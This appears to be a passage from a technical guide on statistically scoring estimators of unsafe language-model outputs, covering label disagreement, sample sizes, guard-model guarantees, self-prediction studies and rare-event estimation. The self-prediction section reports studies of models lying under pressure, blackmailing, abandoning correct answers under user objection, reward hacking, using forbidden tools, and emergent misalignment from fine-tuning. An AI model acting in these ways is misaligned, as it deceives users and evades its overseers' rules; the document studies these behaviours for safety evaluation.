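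An operator enforcing a written policy should therefore predict the verdict of whoever has the final say on that policy, and treat other raters' departures from it as label errors. If the operator instead wants to know how many users will object, it should predict the verdict of a random user, and the probability should reflect disagreement among users. Oesterling and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the policy is vague. Some raters considered it unsafe for a model to change the subject instead of refusing. The operator can settle that by rewriting the policy, which also changes the right probabilities. In all these cases, it helps to keep each rater's labels and score the estimators against each rater separately. If the ranking changes with the rater, the evaluator can't say which estimator is best without choosing whose standard counts.

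### How many unsafe cases a test set holds

Even perfect labels leave the problem of chance. The table shows how many unsafe outputs a random sample of 1,000 contains.

| Base rate | Expected number | Range in about 95% of samples | Sample needed to expect 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 37 to 64 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 to 17 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 to 3 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 1,000,000 |

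When unsafe outputs are rare, the typical relative error in the measured base rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of unsafe outputs found. With 10 unsafe outputs the error is about 32%, and with 100 it is about 10%. An evaluator who finds 10 can't tell whether an estimator that predicted 14 was too high.

Counting responses can also overstate the size of a test. Mishra and colleagues' test set has 6,998 responses, of which about 249 (3.56%) are harmful. But seven language models answered the same 1,000 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to be all harmful or all harmless. Across the full dataset, 1,535 harmful responses came from 509 prompts. The effective number of harmful cases is therefore between the number of prompts that produced harmful responses and the number of harmful responses.

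### What zero unsafe outputs allows one to conclude

If each output has a risk p, the chance of seeing no unsafe output in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all n sampled outputs are clean, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3/n, where the 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. After 1,000 clean outputs, that limit is 0.3%. An inequality that Lamb and colleagues use for held-out data gives the same limit when there are no errors. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean outputs, and a limit of 1 in a million requires three million.

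If none of 1,000 outputs is labeled unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe outputs is about 0.3%, assuming the judge makes no errors. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.001% both fall below that limit, so the result doesn't show which is better. If the judge misses a quarter of unsafe outputs, the limit rises to 0.4%. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs, a result with no "unsafe" labels is practically impossible, since even a model that produces only safe outputs would get about 20.

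### Comparing two estimators on the same items

The better way to compare two estimators scored on the same items is to subtract one penalty from the other on each item and put a confidence interval around the average difference. Checking whether separate intervals around the two scores overlap discards information, because a difficult item usually raises both penalties.

This invented example has 1,000 responses, 50 of them unsafe. The last column is X's Brier penalty minus Y's, so a positive number means Y did better.

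| Responses | Label | X's estimate | Y's estimate | X's penalty | Y's penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 harmless | safe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 50 borderline | safe | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 | +0.07 |
| 20 borderline | unsafe | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| 30 blatant | unsafe | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |

X scores 0.0165 and Y scores 0.0147. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. The intervals are 0.013 to 0.020 for X and 0.010 to 0.019 for Y, so they mostly overlap. If we treat the scores as if they came from different items, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.0018 runs from −0.004 to 0.008, so either estimator could be better.

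The item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.0246, compared with 0.060 for X's penalties and 0.071 for Y's. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.0246/√1,000 = 0.00078, and its confidence interval is 0.0003 to 0.0033. The interval excludes zero, which is evidence that Y is better. Mishra and colleagues declined to rank four of their five fine-tuned classifiers because the confidence intervals overlapped. All five were evaluated on the same responses, so a paired comparison might have separated some of them.

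This formula can be unreliable when there are few unsafe items, and it doesn't directly apply to measures such as AUROC that aren't averages over items. A bootstrap works for both kinds of measure. The evaluator draws 1,000 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the estimators. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. If several responses share a prompt, the evaluator should draw prompts instead of individual responses, keeping each prompt's responses together. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* similarly computes its intervals by drawing whole groups of responses about the same harmful behaviour 10,000 times. A bootstrap still can't account for kinds of unsafe output missing from the sample.

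The interval also accounts only for chance in which items were drawn. In the example, Y's total lead is 1.8 and each changed label moves it by 0.20, so a stricter judge who called nine more of the borderline responses unsafe would erase it. Nine labels are less than 1% of the test set, and the two people in the study by Mishra and colleagues differed by 58 on a set of about the same size.

### A guarantee for new data

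Lamb and colleagues derive limits on a fine-tuned guard's Brier score on new data without needing a separate test set, which is unusual. A guard normally scores better on its training data than on new data, because training picks the settings that happen to fit those examples. Lamb and colleagues keep this gap small by allowing very few settings.

A simple version of the argument goes as follows. If L bits describe everything that training changed, there are at most 2^L possible guards. For any one of them, the chance that its average Brier score on n examples is better than its true score by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Multiplying by 2^L covers all of them at once, and setting the result to 5% gives

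t = √( (L ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n) )

The smallest adjustment that Lamb and colleagues describe for Llama Guard 3 8B takes 80 bits, which gives a t of 0.19 with 792 examples and 0.01 with 300,567. They use a tighter formula and count a few more bits, but the pattern is the same. The table gives the ranges for five guards with these compact adjustments.

| Dataset | Training examples | Brier score on test data | Guaranteed limit |
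|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.118–0.141 | 0.307–0.337 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.104–0.142 | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.118–0.182 | 0.142–0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.122–0.147 | 0.129–0.160 |

On BeaverTails the limits are close to the measured scores. On Egida they are above 0.25, the score for always stating 50%, so they don't guarantee that the guards do any better than that. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes far more parameters, gave better test scores on BeaverTails, about 0.10, but its guaranteed limit was 1, the worst possible score. Holding out some data is often better. On the two smallest datasets, an ordinary limit from held-out data became tighter once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the examples.

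The guarantee assumes that the training examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. That source includes the language model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the mix of user prompts. If any of these changes, the limit no longer applies until someone recomputes it on labelled data from the new source. For instance, the BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca 7B, so the limit of 0.129 doesn't apply when the same guard checks a different model's responses. The Egida responses come from ten models, so the limits there apply to that mixture but not to any one of the ten.

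Lamb and colleagues also assume that every response has a single correct label. Egida's labels are majority votes among five annotators, so its limits don't apply to any single annotator's verdicts.

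## Can models predict their own unsafe behaviour better than a simple baseline?

Asking a new language model how it would behave takes much less work than labelling its outputs, but it only helps if the answers are accurate. Several studies from 2026 compare models' predictions with what the models then did. Most report accuracy, correlation or calibration, so readers have to do some arithmetic to find out whether the models beat a simple baseline.

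### Predicting refusals

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics such as weapons and fraud, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, and a classifier labelled the response as a refusal or not. For a plainly harmful request, predicting a refusal is nearly the same as predicting whether the output will be unsafe, but this doesn't hold for all requests because models also refuse harmless ones.

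Gondil's main measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of other responses for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that the model predicts a refusal whenever some hidden score passes a threshold, and that the scores of refused and answered requests follow two bell curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Under these assumptions, the lowest value in the study, 2.40, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.955, and the highest, 3.51, to 0.993.

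A second number, the criterion, shows where the threshold lies:

c = −½ [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

A negative c means that the model leans towards predicting refusal. The last two columns of the table are estimates explained below.

| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | ECE | Share refused | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 27% | 0.64 |
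| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 | unclear | at most 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 24% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 40% | 0.54 |

Llama distinguishes requests it will refuse from those it won't about as well as Sonnet 4.5 does, but its predictions are wrong almost five times as often because it predicts far too many refusals. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, it would be right 95% of the time. But moving the threshold requires a graded score, and Llama's confidence ratings are poorly suited to this. Predictions it gave the top rating were right only 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions overall.

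Skill can be calculated by treating "I will refuse" as a probability of 100% and "I won't" as 0%, which makes the Brier score equal to the error rate. The baseline always predicts the model's overall refusal rate, which for Sonnet 4 can be worked out from the other figures. Its d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of 9.1%, and it made 60 false alarms, so it must have answered about 660 of the 900 requests and refused about 240, or 27%. The baseline would therefore score 0.196, while Sonnet 4's predictions score 0.070, a skill of 0.64. Llama's published figures don't fit any single refusal rate, but the baseline can never score worse than 0.25, so Llama's skill is at most 0.20.

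All three of the other models therefore clearly beat the base rate. Under the log score they would do worse than the base rate, because every wrong prediction gets an infinite penalty. For a fair log skill score, Gondil would have to ask the models for percentages, or publish how often each model refused after each combination of prediction and confidence rating.

Gondil's data also allow a tougher baseline. The requests are divided into five harm levels, which were fixed before any model saw them. In figures that appear to describe Sonnet 4, the model refused 0.3% of the requests at level 3 and 57% of those at level 4. If it refused everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2, which fits the total of about 240 refusals, a rule that predicts refusal at levels 4 and 5 would make about 65 errors, compared with Sonnet 4's 63. Using each level's refusal rate as the forecast would give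 a Brier score of 0.042, and Sonnet 4's skill against that baseline would be about −0.7.

That comparison puts Sonnet 4 at a disadvantage, because the baseline can use a probability such as 57% while the model could only answer yes or no. About 80% of its "yes" predictions and 0.5% of its "no" predictions preceded a refusal. Replacing its answers with those two probabilities improves its score only to 0.057, which is still worse than the baseline. Using its confidence ratings might help further, but on the current figures, Sonnet 4 predicted its own refusals no better than someone who knew only how harmful each request was.

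### Requests near the boundary

Sensitivity (d′) fell by 40% to 75% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.78 on requests the model almost always answered and 0.51 on those it usually answered. Gondil attributes the drop to real variability in the models' behaviour. With three wordings, "usually answered" means one refusal in three, so a prediction that is the same for every wording can be right at most two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on 66% of these cases and on 69% of those it usually refused, about as accurate as always predicting its more common behaviour on each request. Under a proper scoring rule, a stated refusal probability of one third would have received full credit, but a yes-or-no answer can't express that probability.

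Gondil also concludes that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But when a model sees three wordings of a request, its refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment couldn't have found many ambiguous requests even if they were common.

The definition of the target event matters even more than the boundary. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another, as refusals. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops from 88.9% to 56.8%, but Llama's barely changes.

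### The same question about AI agents in general

Sonnet 4's result against the harm-level baseline suggests that a model may predict its refusals by judging the request, without using anything specific to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests this idea directly on nine models, three of which were run both with and without reasoning. It uses nine behavioural evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and blackmail. Each evaluation has 7 to 33 test conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

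Each model predicted its own rate in each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. They then asked the same question about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. They also checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's measured rates.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
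|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The control shows that the details alone explain the rise from +0.04 to +0.24. Without it, the rise would probably be read as evidence of self-knowledge that models can use once they see the details. A model that reads the test items can identify which ones are likely to lead an AI system to behave unsafely, and it does this equally well when the question isn't about itself. Its predictions also fit other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). An operator could still use the predictions to find risky situations, but not to decide which of two models is safer.

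The same thing happened when Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its own measured rates in other conditions. Its predictions scored +0.19, while those of a different model that read the same record scored +0.28. Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the confidence interval (−0.12 to +0.17) is consistent with a modest gain.

The result does not prove that models lack self-knowledge, for two reasons. First, some evaluations contain little model-specific behaviour to predict. Models tend to do well and badly on the same exam subjects, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. The share is about 97% for violations of an airline's booking policy, but the models had to predict those from only the start of a long interaction. Second, predictions based on the exact items still had a small correlation with the model's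 behaviour (+0.12, with an interval that excludes zero) after allowing for how other models behave.

First-person wording changes the rates that models predict. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they specified beforehand.

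They recommend the generic question because it is less biased, but it isn't more accurate. With the exact items, the average absolute error is 0.24 for the generic question and 0.23 for the question about the model itself. Reward hacking here means choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points. For its rate, the estimate from the generic question based on a description was 31 percentage points too high, while the estimate from the question about the model itself was 2 percentage points too low.

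### From a correlation to a skill score

Like AUROC, a correlation stays the same if every prediction is divided by ten. To get a skill score, compare the predictions with a baseline that always states the model's average measured rate. Expanding the squared error gives

skill = r² − (r − s/t)² − (b/t)²

where r is the correlation, s and t are the standard deviations of the predicted and measured rates, and b is the average error. The last two terms can only lower the skill, so it can't exceed r². A correlation of 0.24 allows a skill of at most 0.06. The published +0.24 is an average, and individual evaluations reach +0.43, which would allow 0.18. Blandfort and Pawar would need to report the mean squared error and the variance of the measured rates for each evaluation, and their released measurements should be enough to calculate both.

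One skill score can be calculated from the published figures. PropensityBench tests whether an AI agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool. Given only a description, every model predicted a rate of 0% or nearly 0% in every condition. These predictions were on average 42 points too low, so the real rate must have averaged about 42%. For individual runs, always predicting 0% has a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.24 for always predicting 42%, which gives a skill score of about −0.7 relative to that baseline.

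Absolute error allows another comparison, but only a rough one because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Using the average of the other models' measured rates as the prediction gave an error of 0.18. Predictions based on the exact items had an error of 0.23, which is a skill of about −0.3 relative to that average. Blandfort and Pawar use the average to separate shared behaviour from behaviour specific to one model, not as a baseline that self-prediction must beat. But an operator who has already tested several models in the same conditions can calculate it without querying the new model.

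### Self-predictions scored with squared error

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, score stated probabilities with squared error, a proper scoring rule. In four of their benchmark's nine tasks, the model states a number between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues compare the model's squared error with the error of always stating the average of the true values. The prompts come from collections on mathematics, coding, social bias and safety.

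In some of the tasks, the model predicts whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. Zeng and colleagues added a false note about a person's weight to an arithmetic problem with the answer 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, although both had predicted that the note would not change their answers.

The best of 18 models had an average skill of +0.147 over the nine tasks. This average is easy to misread because two of the tasks, in which a model predicts its own full output or writes an edit that changes its answer, have a baseline of zero, so any partial success counts as skill. The table shows results for two smaller models after training on a mixture of all the tasks.

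| Task | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.073 | −0.040 |
| How likely are you to be right? | −0.003 | −0.044 |
| How confident did you say you were earlier? | −0.056 | −0.034 |
| How often will this feature appear in your output? | +0.056 | −0.037 |
| Average of all nine tasks | +0.12 | +0.13 |

Seven of the eight scores for stated probabilities are below zero, so a constant prediction would have done better, even after training. Without the two tasks that have a zero baseline, both averages fall to almost exactly zero. Part of the shortfall comes from formatting, because an answer the software can't read counts as the largest possible error. Formatting also accounts for some of the benefit of training. Zeng and colleagues estimate that 38% of GPT-OSS's improvement and 88% of Qwen's came from better predictions, and the rest came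 from more readable answers.

These scores are also on a different scale from the usual skill score, which divides the difference between the two errors by the baseline's error. Zeng and colleagues report only the difference. The baseline's error can't exceed 0.25, so the usual skill score is at least four times as far from zero. Qwen's +0.056 becomes at least 0.22, and its −0.073 becomes −0.29 or worse. Publishing the baseline's error for each task would let readers calculate the exact values. A separate result for the safety prompts would be more useful here, because in one task the model estimates how likely it is to handle such a request appropriately.

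### Evidence for self-knowledge

Some results do suggest that a model has information about its own behaviour that other models lack. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour. Zeng and colleagues found a similar advantage for one pair of models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, but in another pair Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on the kind of question used in training, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they had partly learned to describe their earlier versions.

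In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report the clearest link between models' self-ratings and their harmful behaviour. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in many other ways, and then retrained them on correct data. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with a judge's ratings of their responses.

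This study compares models with one another, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compare situations for a single model, so both results can be right. A model's answers about itself may reflect a drastic change in its training without predicting which prompts are risky. A simpler explanation is that a model whose training led it to give harmful answers may call itself evil because that is another harmful answer. Asking the same model versions about AI systems in general would help test this.

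The ratings aren't probabilities either. The judge scored only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, on a scale from harmless to overtly harmful. After the second round of training, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on average, while the judge's average score was still 0.43. To calculate skill, Vaugrante and colleagues would have to ask each version of the model how likely it was to give a harmful response to each prompt, then count how often it did.

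### Reading the prediction from internal states

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict how Llama 3.1 8B would behave from its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it generated any output. The probes learned from records of the model's actual behaviour, often fewer than a thousand examples. Ashok and May then used separate data to find a confidence threshold above which a probe was right at least 90% of the time. Below that threshold, the probe made no prediction and the model answered as usual.

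One test gave the model malicious and harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and instructed it to refuse the malicious ones. The probe made a prediction for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. The probe was less accurate when the model's answers were long, and the probes couldn't predict whether an answer to an exam question would be correct.

If the probe states 0% or 100% when it is confident and 50% otherwise, these two figures imply a Brier score of at most 0.83 × 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.25 ≈ 0.126. If the model refused half of the prompts, always stating 50% would score 0.25, and the probe's skill would be at least 0.50. If the model refused only a tenth of them, always stating 10% would score 0.09, and the limit wouldn't guarantee any skill. To calculate the actual skill, Ashok and May would have to report the share of refusals and the probe's probabilities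 for every prompt, including those below the threshold.

A probe also needs to be compared with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt, a control like the question about AI agents in general. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this control to experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. In one experiment, the label depended on whether a fact the model had learned or a false statement in the prompt influenced the model more. Gemma 3 27B predicted one version of these labels with 48% accuracy, while a simple classifier that saw only two names from the example, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

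In the WildJailbreak test, the model had instructions to refuse malicious prompts, so a classifier that recognised such prompts from their wording might predict the refusals as well as a probe does. An operator doesn't need to know whether a probe detects the model's intentions or only the topic of the prompt, as long as its probabilities are good. But if a text classifier scores as well, the operator can use it without the model's activations, and only has to retrain it when a new model refuses different requests.

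## How can estimates of very rare unsafe outputs be scored?

An evaluator needs to see about 100 unsafe outputs from a prompt to measure their probability to within roughly 10%. If that probability is one in a million, the evaluator must sample about 100 million outputs. Checking an estimator on 100 such prompts would take ten billion outputs. An ordinary test set would almost certainly contain no unsafe outputs from these prompts, so an estimate of zero would score best even though it is wrong.

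An estimator for rare outputs is only useful if it takes far less compute than measuring their probability directly, but scoring the estimator requires that direct measurement. Researchers have therefore tested such estimators where direct measurement takes unusually little compute: on tiny models, on narrowly defined events, or on risks closer to one in a thousand than one in a million.

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

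Wu and Hilton studied this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. Their target event is that a particular token gets the highest logit, which makes it the model's next token. Only the input is random. It is a string of 21 to 34 tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution. There are eight such distributions, including hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code and Spanish words. The target tokens are harmless stand-ins for unsafe outputs, and no judge has to label them.

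To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. A simple random sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing a token whose probability is one in ten million.

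Even with 4.3 billion inputs, the measured probabilities used as ground truth contain some noise. A token at the top of the probability range appears about 43,000 times, but the rarest tokens in the test appeared only five times. With five occurrences, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about a third of the measured value to 2.3 times that value.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The evaluator draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token is more common, then corrects for the alteration by giving each input a weight:

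weight = (probability of the input under the original distribution) / (its probability under the altered one)

The estimate is the total weight of the inputs that produced the target, divided by the number of inputs drawn. Suppose 100 of 1,000 altered inputs produce the target, and each is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution than under the altered one. Each then has a weight of 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. One version of this method, ITGIS, changes token probabilities at each position separately. The other, MHIS, starts from a random input and replaces one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that work together.

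The remaining methods extrapolate from the model's activations, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. QLD splits each activation into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. If both parts contribute equally to the event, QLD needs about 10,000 samples to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, whereas plain sampling needs about 100 million. QLD has no advantage over plain sampling if only one part matters.

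Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is undefined for an estimate of zero. Since several methods often returned zero, they replaced each estimate x with

a·xᶜ + b

and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and distribution. To avoid rewarding a correction that merely fits the tokens it is tested on, they left out one token at a time, fitted the correction to the others, and scored it on the one left out.

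The baseline uses the same estimate for every token, chosen to give the lowest loss, because plain sampling would return zero for nearly every token and the correction would turn all those zeros into the same number. The table shows the loss averaged over the eight distributions.

| Model | Best constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
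| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

On the largest model, MHIS has a skill of 0.44 relative to the constant, and GLD has a skill of 0.05. In absolute terms, a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is about four times too low or eleven times too high. Wu and Hilton also report squared log error, after fitting a separate correction for it. By that measure, MHIS is typically off by a factor of about 5 on the largest model, and the constant by a factor of about 14.

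The averages don't show how much the results differ between distributions. MHIS has the lowest loss in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, ITGIS in 11 and QLD in one. On the largest model, MHIS has a loss of 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another, where the constant has a loss of 2.49. An evaluator who tested only Spanish words would rank MHIS below QLD on all three models.

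The methods' compute is also harder to compare than their common budget suggests. ITGIS and MHIS need new samples for each target token, or about 17 million model calls for 256 tokens, while plain sampling can use the same samples for every token. In 17 million calls, a one-in-a-million token would appear about 17 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 24%. The best constant is therefore a fair substitute for plain sampling if the operator cares about one token, but much too weak if the operator cares about all of them.

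Despite the results, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* expresses more interest in extrapolating from activations than in importance sampling. Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a given output, but easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

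### What changes without the correction

The fitted correction requires the true probabilities, which an operator doesn't have. It also removes much of a method's consistent bias. If a method's estimates were all a hundred times too high, the correction could divide them by a hundred and the method would score perfectly. Wu and Hilton's losses therefore mainly measure how much information each method provides after recalibration, and are little help in judging whether its raw estimates are usable.

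Parulekar and Liu (2026) make this criticism in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and score raw estimates on the same models, distributions and true probabilities. QLD becomes the strongest of the three older methods, although it tends to overestimate, while ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens. The correction had partly hidden both the overestimates and the zeros.

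Scoring raw estimates requires a loss that can handle zeros. In the earlier terms, where a scoring rule is a set of weights on decision thresholds c, Parulekar and Liu use the weight

w(c) = 1 / (c + ε)^α

where ε is a tiny positive number. With ε = 0, setting α to 0 gives squared error and setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate get exactly the same penalty. Any ε above zero makes the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and the rule stays strictly proper.

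A finite penalty can still be very large. In one of their comparisons, α is 2 and ε is 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million risk then gets a penalty of about three million, compared with 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. One such zero among 256 tokens raises the average loss by about 12,000. The average then depends almost entirely on the number of zeros and on ε, much as the log score depends on the floor an evaluator chooses. It would be clearer to report both how often each method returns zero and its score on the other estimates.

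Parulekar and Liu also test a new estimator that uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if 10% of the cases that reach each of six stages pass it, the overall chance is one in a million, and a thousand cases per stage can be enough to estimate it. After each stage, the method discards the cases that failed, copies the rest, and alters the copies slightly so that they differ. In this estimator, the cases are activations, and each stage brings the target token's logit closer to the highest logit.

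The best-scoring method depends on the loss. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting scores better than all three older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties with QLD on the two-layer model. It also has lower squared log error than QLD at all three sizes. With α = 2 or the ordinary Itakura–Saito loss, QLD scores best, because those losses penalize underestimates much more heavily and QLD's errors are mostly overestimates. An operator worried about missing risks could reasonably prefer QLD, but its better scores on those losses don't show that its estimates are closer to the truth.

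The accuracy of multilevel splitting also depends on the distribution it samples from. Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to the model's activations and trace some severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs to a poor fit in its tails, an error that more computation wouldn't remove.

The same idea can be used for whole responses by applying it to partial ones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency than plain sampling on safety tasks. The ideal guide would be the probability that a partial response ends up unsafe, which ProbGuard tries to predict. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training a model to predict this probability is itself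 a rare-event problem, since an event with probability μ gives only one positive example per 1/μ ordinary runs.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk among n queries, which they call the worst-query risk. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast it for 10,000 to 90,000 new queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances.

To make the true probability easy to compute, the researchers mostly narrowed the event to the model writing one specific harmful sentence. A language model assigns an exact probability to any sentence, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so computing it takes one pass through the model and involves no sampling noise. But the probability of one sentence may be a poor guide to the chance of a harmful answer worded differently.

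The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest test queries. Let Q(n) be the risk that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 2.67 and then 1.78, so one query in 10,000 should have a risk above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a risk above 1.7%. In practice they fit a line through the ten riskiest test queries, which makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

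Their main measure of error is the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual risks. It was 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for this method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline, which fits a bell curve to transformed risks from all the test queries. Yet 72% of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The size of the errors in the other 28% matters more to an operator than the overall average. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those errors must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

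Jones and colleagues also report how often each method guessed too low, which was 34% of the time for theirs and 72% for the baseline. They treat 50% as unbiased. But their forecast of the worst-query risk is Q(n), and the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. A forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would therefore guess too low about 63% of the time. By that standard, the new method is more biased towards overestimating risk than it appears when compared with 50%, and the baseline is closer to neutral in direction, though its errors are larger.

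### Importance sampling on whole responses

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a given query gets a response that an automated judge counts as harmful. The method samples from a less safe version of the model and weights each response by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the less safe version. The estimate is correct on average if the less safe version can write everything the original can. Even then, it will usually be too low if the less safe version rarely writes the kinds of harmful response that the original would.

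The test used 313 harmful queries and five models. To estimate the true probability of a harmful response, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses per query from each original model. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it always chose its most probable token, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the queries when sampled 10,000 times.

The error is the average logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the 10,000-sample result, and the baseline is plain sampling with the same number of responses. Importance sampling matched the 10,000-sample results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a risk of one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

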